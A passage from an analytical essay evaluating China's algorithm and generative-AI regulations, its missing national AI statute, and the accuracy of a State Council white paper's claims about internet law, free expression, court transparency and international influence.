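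In November 2024 the four agencies behind the algorithm provisions began a special campaign against manipulated trending lists, unfair pricing and the mistreatment of delivery workers. The provisions had covered all three since March 2022, so the campaign suggests that regulators still saw problems and that routine enforcement had not been enough.

### The later rules on AI

The agencies signed the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions already covered chatbots, but the CAC decided that it needed a separate rule and published a draft in April 2023. Sheehan (2023) wrote in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that chatbots might never meet the draft's requirement that both training data and output be "true and accurate".

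The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023 and was much less strict. Providers must take effective steps to make their data and output more accurate, but need not guarantee accuracy. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

The bigger change was in how regulators used algorithm filing. The generative AI measures require providers to file under the existing rules, but Sheehan reports that regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. This made what had been a notification close to a licence. A draft standard from October 2023 set out possible tests: objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts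 had to be acceptable.

This practice is hard to reconcile with the algorithm provisions, which give incomplete documents as the only ground for refusing a filing. A company reading Article 25 would not learn that its product might have to wait for approval, even though a regulator might argue that an unconvincing self-assessment is incomplete. That is a more serious weakness than a low fine for a government that presents its internet policy as governance by law.

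Labelling developed in a more orderly way. Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 expanded the two brief articles in the deep synthesis provisions into a detailed system. Providers must add labels that people can see or hear and record the content's origin in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for that information. If it is missing but a platform detects signs of AI generation, the platform must tell users that the content is suspected to be synthetic. A clip made with the face-swapping app should therefore keep its label when it is posted elsewhere, or regain one if somebody has removed it.

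### The missing AI statute

All of these are narrow rules that were issued quickly, and China has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law that would rank above them. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included a draft AI law, and that July Sheehan expected a national law "in the years ahead".

Officials were still promising to speed up work on an AI law in 2026. Jiang Yi, spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, did so on 31 July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same commission, said that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation on AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of the technology. Caixin reported the remarks and noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Three days later the legislature's Standing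 Committee ended a session at which it adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but not on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Local legislatures have started to make their own AI rules in the absence of a national statute. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, describes their work as exploratory work for later national rules on AI safety. A national statute could let regulators impose much larger fines, as the Personal Information Protection Law did for privacy, and could settle whether companies need approval before releasing a model.

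## Whether the paper describes a model for other countries

The SCIO claims that China has pioneered a "distinctively Chinese model of internet governance" and has shared its experience with the world. It makes this claim about internet governance as a whole, not separately about the regulation of algorithms or AI. The SCIO does not ask other governments to adopt Chinese laws. It describes the system as a response to China's own conditions, including the world's largest online population, and defends every state's right to govern its own internet. Those principles allow China to offer its system as an example, but hardly to expect other countries to copy it.

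### The government's case

The government's best argument is that China regulated the internet heavily and its digital economy still grew. The State Council Information Office says internet law is meant to guarantee healthy development, "not to hold it back". It values China's digital economy at RMB 45.5 trillion in 2021, the second largest in the world. That figure is good evidence that strict rules are compatible with growth, though not that they caused it. Zou (2026), a law professor in Beijing, extends the argument to AI in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Zou writes that the amended Cybersecurity Law treats AI neither simply as a risk to contain nor as a field exempt from regulation.

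China also regulated some technologies early. Its algorithm provisions took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the European Union's AI Act entered into force. The EU law covers far more, but a government that waits for a comprehensive law may leave people unprotected in the meantime.

The SCIO says that drafters of the three data statutes sought opinions from citizens and organisations, online and offline. The history of the algorithm and AI rules gives this claim some support. A magazine investigation led to the clause on delivery workers, and the CAC relaxed its draft on generative AI before issuing the final version.

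The last argument is cyber sovereignty, which the SCIO derives from the sovereign equality of states in the United Nations Charter. The principle appeals to governments that depend on foreign platforms and had little say in how the internet developed. However, it protects states from each other and does not protect citizens from their own government.

Zhu (2023) supported the paper in *Strengthening the law-based cyberspace governance in China*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN. Zhu, a constitutional law scholar at the same university as Zou, called the paper the government's first comprehensive account of the subject. He praised the hierarchy of legal norms, the internet courts and the use of online channels to gather opinions. He wrote that China should do more, but concluded that the world "should welcome China's commitment". The commentary mostly restates the paper's account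 and does not compare China with any other country, so it adds little evidence that the system would work elsewhere.

### How the Chinese and English versions differ

Besides calling the cybersecurity rules complete, the published English makes several other claims that are stronger than the State Council Information Office's Chinese text.

| Subject | Published English | Closer translation of the Chinese |
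|---|---|---|
| International standing | "in line with international best practice" | in line with common international practice (国际通行做法) |
| Internet law as a whole | governance improved by "developing a complete system" | working hard to build a complete system (努力构建) |
| Respect for personal information | "recognized as essential by all" | a good situation has begun to take shape (初步形成) |
| Court cases | "All cases relating to cyberspace are accessible" | four platforms make internet cases public (公开网络司法案件) |
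| Opinions on draft laws | "are heard and can be adopted" | widely heard and fully absorbed (广泛听取、充分吸纳) |

In the last row, the Chinese wording is stronger than the English, so the translators did not exaggerate everywhere. The differences still affect what foreign readers take from the paper. For example, Zhu, writing in English, repeated that Beijing "has developed a complete system of laws and regulations", though the Chinese text describes that system as a work in progress.

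The first row matters most to whether the paper describes a model for other countries. "Best practice" means that China does something better than most countries, whereas "common practice", the Chinese wording, means only that many countries do it. The Chinese wording is much easier to defend. Many governments have data protection laws, and some are adopting controls that China introduced earlier. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that India made labels for synthetic content mandatory in February 2026, five months after China's detailed labelling rules took effect. But if Chinese practice is common, other countries have less reason to learn it from China.

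### Three criticisms and the official replies

Critics argue that Chinese law constrains companies and users more than it constrains the party and its regulators. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) describes the party as controlling the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. If so, no independent body can hold the party to the law. The data statutes fit this description, since they allow large fines against companies but leave breaches by state bodies mostly to internal discipline.

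Chinese officials do not accept that party leadership and the rule of law conflict. The SCIO includes "observance of the law by all" in its account of law-based governance, and the Personal Information Protection Law imposes duties on state agencies. In CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation of the official report on a November 2025 meeting, Xi names five principles for governing the internet, with party leadership first and the rule of law fourth. The order may be a convention, but he also told departments to work under the party centre's "centralized and unified leadership". The officials' argument shows that state agencies have legal duties, but not that anyone outside the party can enforce them.

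Human rights organisations object more strongly to the restrictions on speech. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* accuses the authorities of systematically denying freedom of expression. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, still rated China "closed", its worst category, in October 2026. It reported that censors had blocked news and social media posts about flash floods in Tibet.

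The SCIO argues in its defence that the internet is a public space, where the state must act against information that threatens national security, the public interest or other people's rights. It says China balances freedom and order. All governments restrict some speech, so the dispute is about which restrictions are justified and who can challenge them. China's position is weak on both points, because its laws ban vaguely defined content, such as material that harms the nation's "reputation", and its courts are not independent.

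Special campaigns also make enforcement hard for companies to predict. A platform can read the law but does not know which problem the CAC will pursue next, or how hard. Freedom House's 2025 report on China describes a Qinglang campaign around that year's Spring Festival, in which the authorities urged platforms to remove content that was "provoking extreme opposition" or "advocating bad culture". Platforms removed more than a million items. The two quoted phrases give moderators no clear test, so the safest course for a company is to delete too much.

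According to the SCIO, the campaigns deal with problems of "strong public concern". This defence is sometimes fair, as with the 2024 campaign on the treatment of delivery workers. At the November 2025 meeting, Xi called for "long-term mechanisms" and more precise governance, which suggests that the leadership also sees limits to short campaigns. But he also demanded decisive action against "online chaos" in the same speech, so campaigns are unlikely to disappear.

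### Does China fully respect the right to express ideas?

The SCIO's statement that China "fully respects netizens' right to express ideas and exchange views" is as strong in Chinese as in the English translation.

Freedom House, a US pro-democracy research group, gave China 9 out of 100 points for internet freedom in 2026, the same as in 2025. China received 7 of 25 points for access, 2 of 35 for limits on content and 0 of 40 for users' rights. The assessment covers June 2025 to May 2026. Vesteinsson places China among the world's worst environments for internet freedom, along with Iran and Myanmar.

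Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions, with more points for freer conditions. It treats restrictions on speech as legitimate if they are necessary, proportionate, transparent and open to appeal. China had the same total in each category in the 2025 edition, which gives its score on every question. Five of its nine points were for the quality of its infrastructure. It received one point each for affordability, limits on state control of connections, diversity of information and people's ability to organise online, and none on the other 16 questions, so almost none of its score reflects free speech.

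The scores have limitations. They are expert judgments, and budget constraints have changed how Freedom House makes them. Outside researchers used to draft each country's scores and discuss them at regional meetings, but for the 2025 edition Freedom House's staff did most of this work and consulted independent experts on a majority of countries. In 2026 it paused its coverage of 34 countries, leaving 38. China cannot score below zero on users' rights, so the index would not register any further decline there.

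Freedom House's independence can also be questioned. The Star's *Myanmar and China have lowest internet freedom* (2024) described it as "funded by the US Congress but run independently". *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, called Freedom House's internet report "more polemic than dispassionate analysis". ITIF objected that the report's method penalised countries like the United States, and wanted it to focus on true violations such as political persecution.

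China also does badly on ITIF's narrower test. According to Freedom House's 2025 report, six activists received prison sentences of 3 to 12 years for organising an opposition party, in a case based mainly on their online activities. The authorities cut off the journalist Gao Yu's internet and mobile connections in retaliation for her online commentary. Censors deleted discussion of a car attack that killed dozens of people in Zhuhai. These cases are better evidence than the score because they contradict the SCIO's statement even if one rejects Freedom House's method.

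The same report shows that online protest can still help change policy. In July 2024, online and street protests led the government to weaken a policy change that would have hurt investors in bankrupt companies. However, censors also removed criticism of a planned digital identity system for internet users. This weakens the SCIO's claim about public consultation, because people who can send comments to a regulator but cannot publish them cannot use them to persuade each other.

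### Are all internet cases open to the public?

The statement in the English version that all internet cases are accessible conflicts with the courts' rules. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reports that the Supreme People's Court issued rules in 2010, 2013 and 2016 that made judgments public by default, with exceptions. The 2016 rules exempt juvenile crime, for example, so the courts should not publish a judgment against a teenager for online fraud. The Chinese version, which omits "all", is accurate for the many cases that the courts publish.

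Even so, the courts had become much less open by the time the white paper appeared. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that about 11 million of more than 117 million judgments had disappeared from China Judgments Online, the main public database, in roughly three months. Most were criminal cases, and they included all the death penalty verdicts issued by the Supreme People's Court. ChinaFile, an online magazine, cautioned that officials may have reposted some of the cases later, but it also reported further removals after that year's.

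According to the South China Morning Post, the Supreme People's Court acknowledged that the number of judgments uploaded each year also fell, from 19.2 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2022 and about 5.1 million in 2023. The 2021 removals and the 2022 fall happened before the white paper was published, though the 2023 total was not available until afterward.

In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) used their own copy of all 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018 to investigate why criminal cases disappeared from public view. They concluded that the deletions probably resulted from overlapping and often improvised concerns. They argue that courts manage what they disclose to avoid criticism and improve their standing with the public and the party. Their findings suggest that the gaps are not random, so the remaining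 cases may make the courts look better than they are.

*Missing Cases in China's Courts*, a project of the China Data Lab at the University of California San Diego, estimates how many judgments are missing. Chinese courts number their cases in sequence, so the total can be estimated from the numbers of the published cases. Statisticians used the same idea in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If *k* is the number of published cases and *m* is the highest case number among them, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For a court with 400 published cases and a highest number of 1,000, the estimate is about 1,002 cases, of which 40 per cent are public.

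The formula assumes that the published cases are a random sample. If a court withheld its latest cases, the highest visible number would be too low and the court would seem more open than it was. The researchers also have few official totals for individual courts to check their results against. Still, they found that whole categories of cases had disappeared since 2021, according to China Data Lab's project summary.

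These figures cover every kind of dispute, so they don't show what share of internet cases is missing. A case without a published judgment may still appear on one of the three other court websites the SCIO lists, which cover procedure, trials and enforcement.

The Supreme People's Court defended the reduction in December 2023. The court said that the database was hard to use, that judgments exposed private information, and that bulk downloading by outsiders created a security risk, according to Pekingnology (2023), a newsletter on Chinese policy. The privacy concern is reasonable, but courts can remove names and addresses without withholding whole judgments. In November 2022, the court had ordered judges to upload all their judgments to an internal database that only court staff can use, according to a leaked document described by the Council on Foreign Relations.

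Chinese lawyers and scholars objected publicly. Pekingnology's *He Haibo says China's online publication of judgments must NOT regress* presents the arguments of He, a law professor at Tsinghua University. In January 2024 the Supreme People's Court promised to publish more judgments. Firstpost reported that Ryan Mitchell, a law professor in Hong Kong, welcomed the court's support for publication but warned of "selective transparency", in which courts could still hide politically sensitive cases.

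The problem persisted two years later. Caixin Global (2026) found that courts were routinely removing judges' names and case numbers from published judgments, and reported an order to stop concealing judges' identities. Missing case numbers make it harder for researchers to estimate how many judgments the courts have withheld.

### Have other countries adopted Chinese rules?

The white paper's examples of international influence are diplomatic, and it names no country that has copied a Chinese law. China issued data security initiatives with the Arab League in 2021 and with five Central Asian states in 2022. It submitted a code of conduct for information security to the UN with other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security group. It also signed cybersecurity memorandums with countries including Thailand and Indonesia. These agreements show that other governments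 will cooperate with China and support some of its positions.

Similar laws are also weak evidence that other countries followed China. Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law requires some companies to store data in the country, as China's 2016 law does. But Russia has required companies to store its citizens' personal data locally since 2015, so the idea need not have come from China. Matching text would be stronger evidence, as would testimony from drafters of the kind Sheehan collected on the origins of the algorithm provisions.

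China has also borrowed from abroad, as the SCIO acknowledges. The Personal Information Protection Law's turnover-based fines resemble those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect three years earlier. A country that wants strong privacy law could take this part of China's system directly from Europe. The more distinctive parts, such as the duty to promote "mainstream value orientations", depend on a ruling party that decides what those values are.

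### From the internet to AI

In October 2023, seven months after the white paper, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It applied several of the paper's principles to AI, calling for equal emphasis on development and security and for respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws. It also supported talks at the UN on an international body to govern AI.

The SCIO's June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, made China's proposals part of a wider argument about reforming international institutions. In July, China submitted a position paper to a new permanent UN forum on the security of digital technologies. *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), a *China Daily* report reprinted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summarises China's principle of "digital sovereignty". Under this principle, each country may choose its own path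 of AI development and its own AI technologies and products; no country should impose rules on others, and small groups of countries should not replace international governance.

This extends cyber sovereignty from control of networks to choice of technology. Xin Yanyan, an official at the centre that reprinted the report, argued that the principle would help poorer countries develop their own technology and remove barriers to scientific exchange. Zhang Xin, a law professor in Beijing, said it would give developing countries a larger role in writing the rules. Both benefits are possible, but the report quotes no critics and no one from those countries.

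China's most concrete proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi presented it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. According to Fudan University, the organisation would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, probably from headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua reported that China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026.

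The initiative and the UN paper mainly concern relations between states, and neither contains a request for other countries to adopt China's rules on algorithm filing or content. The new organisation could have more influence on domestic law, because its planned work includes rules and standards. If its members adopted standards based on Chinese ones, that would be much better evidence than the diplomatic agreements in the 2023 white paper that China's system is a model for other countries.
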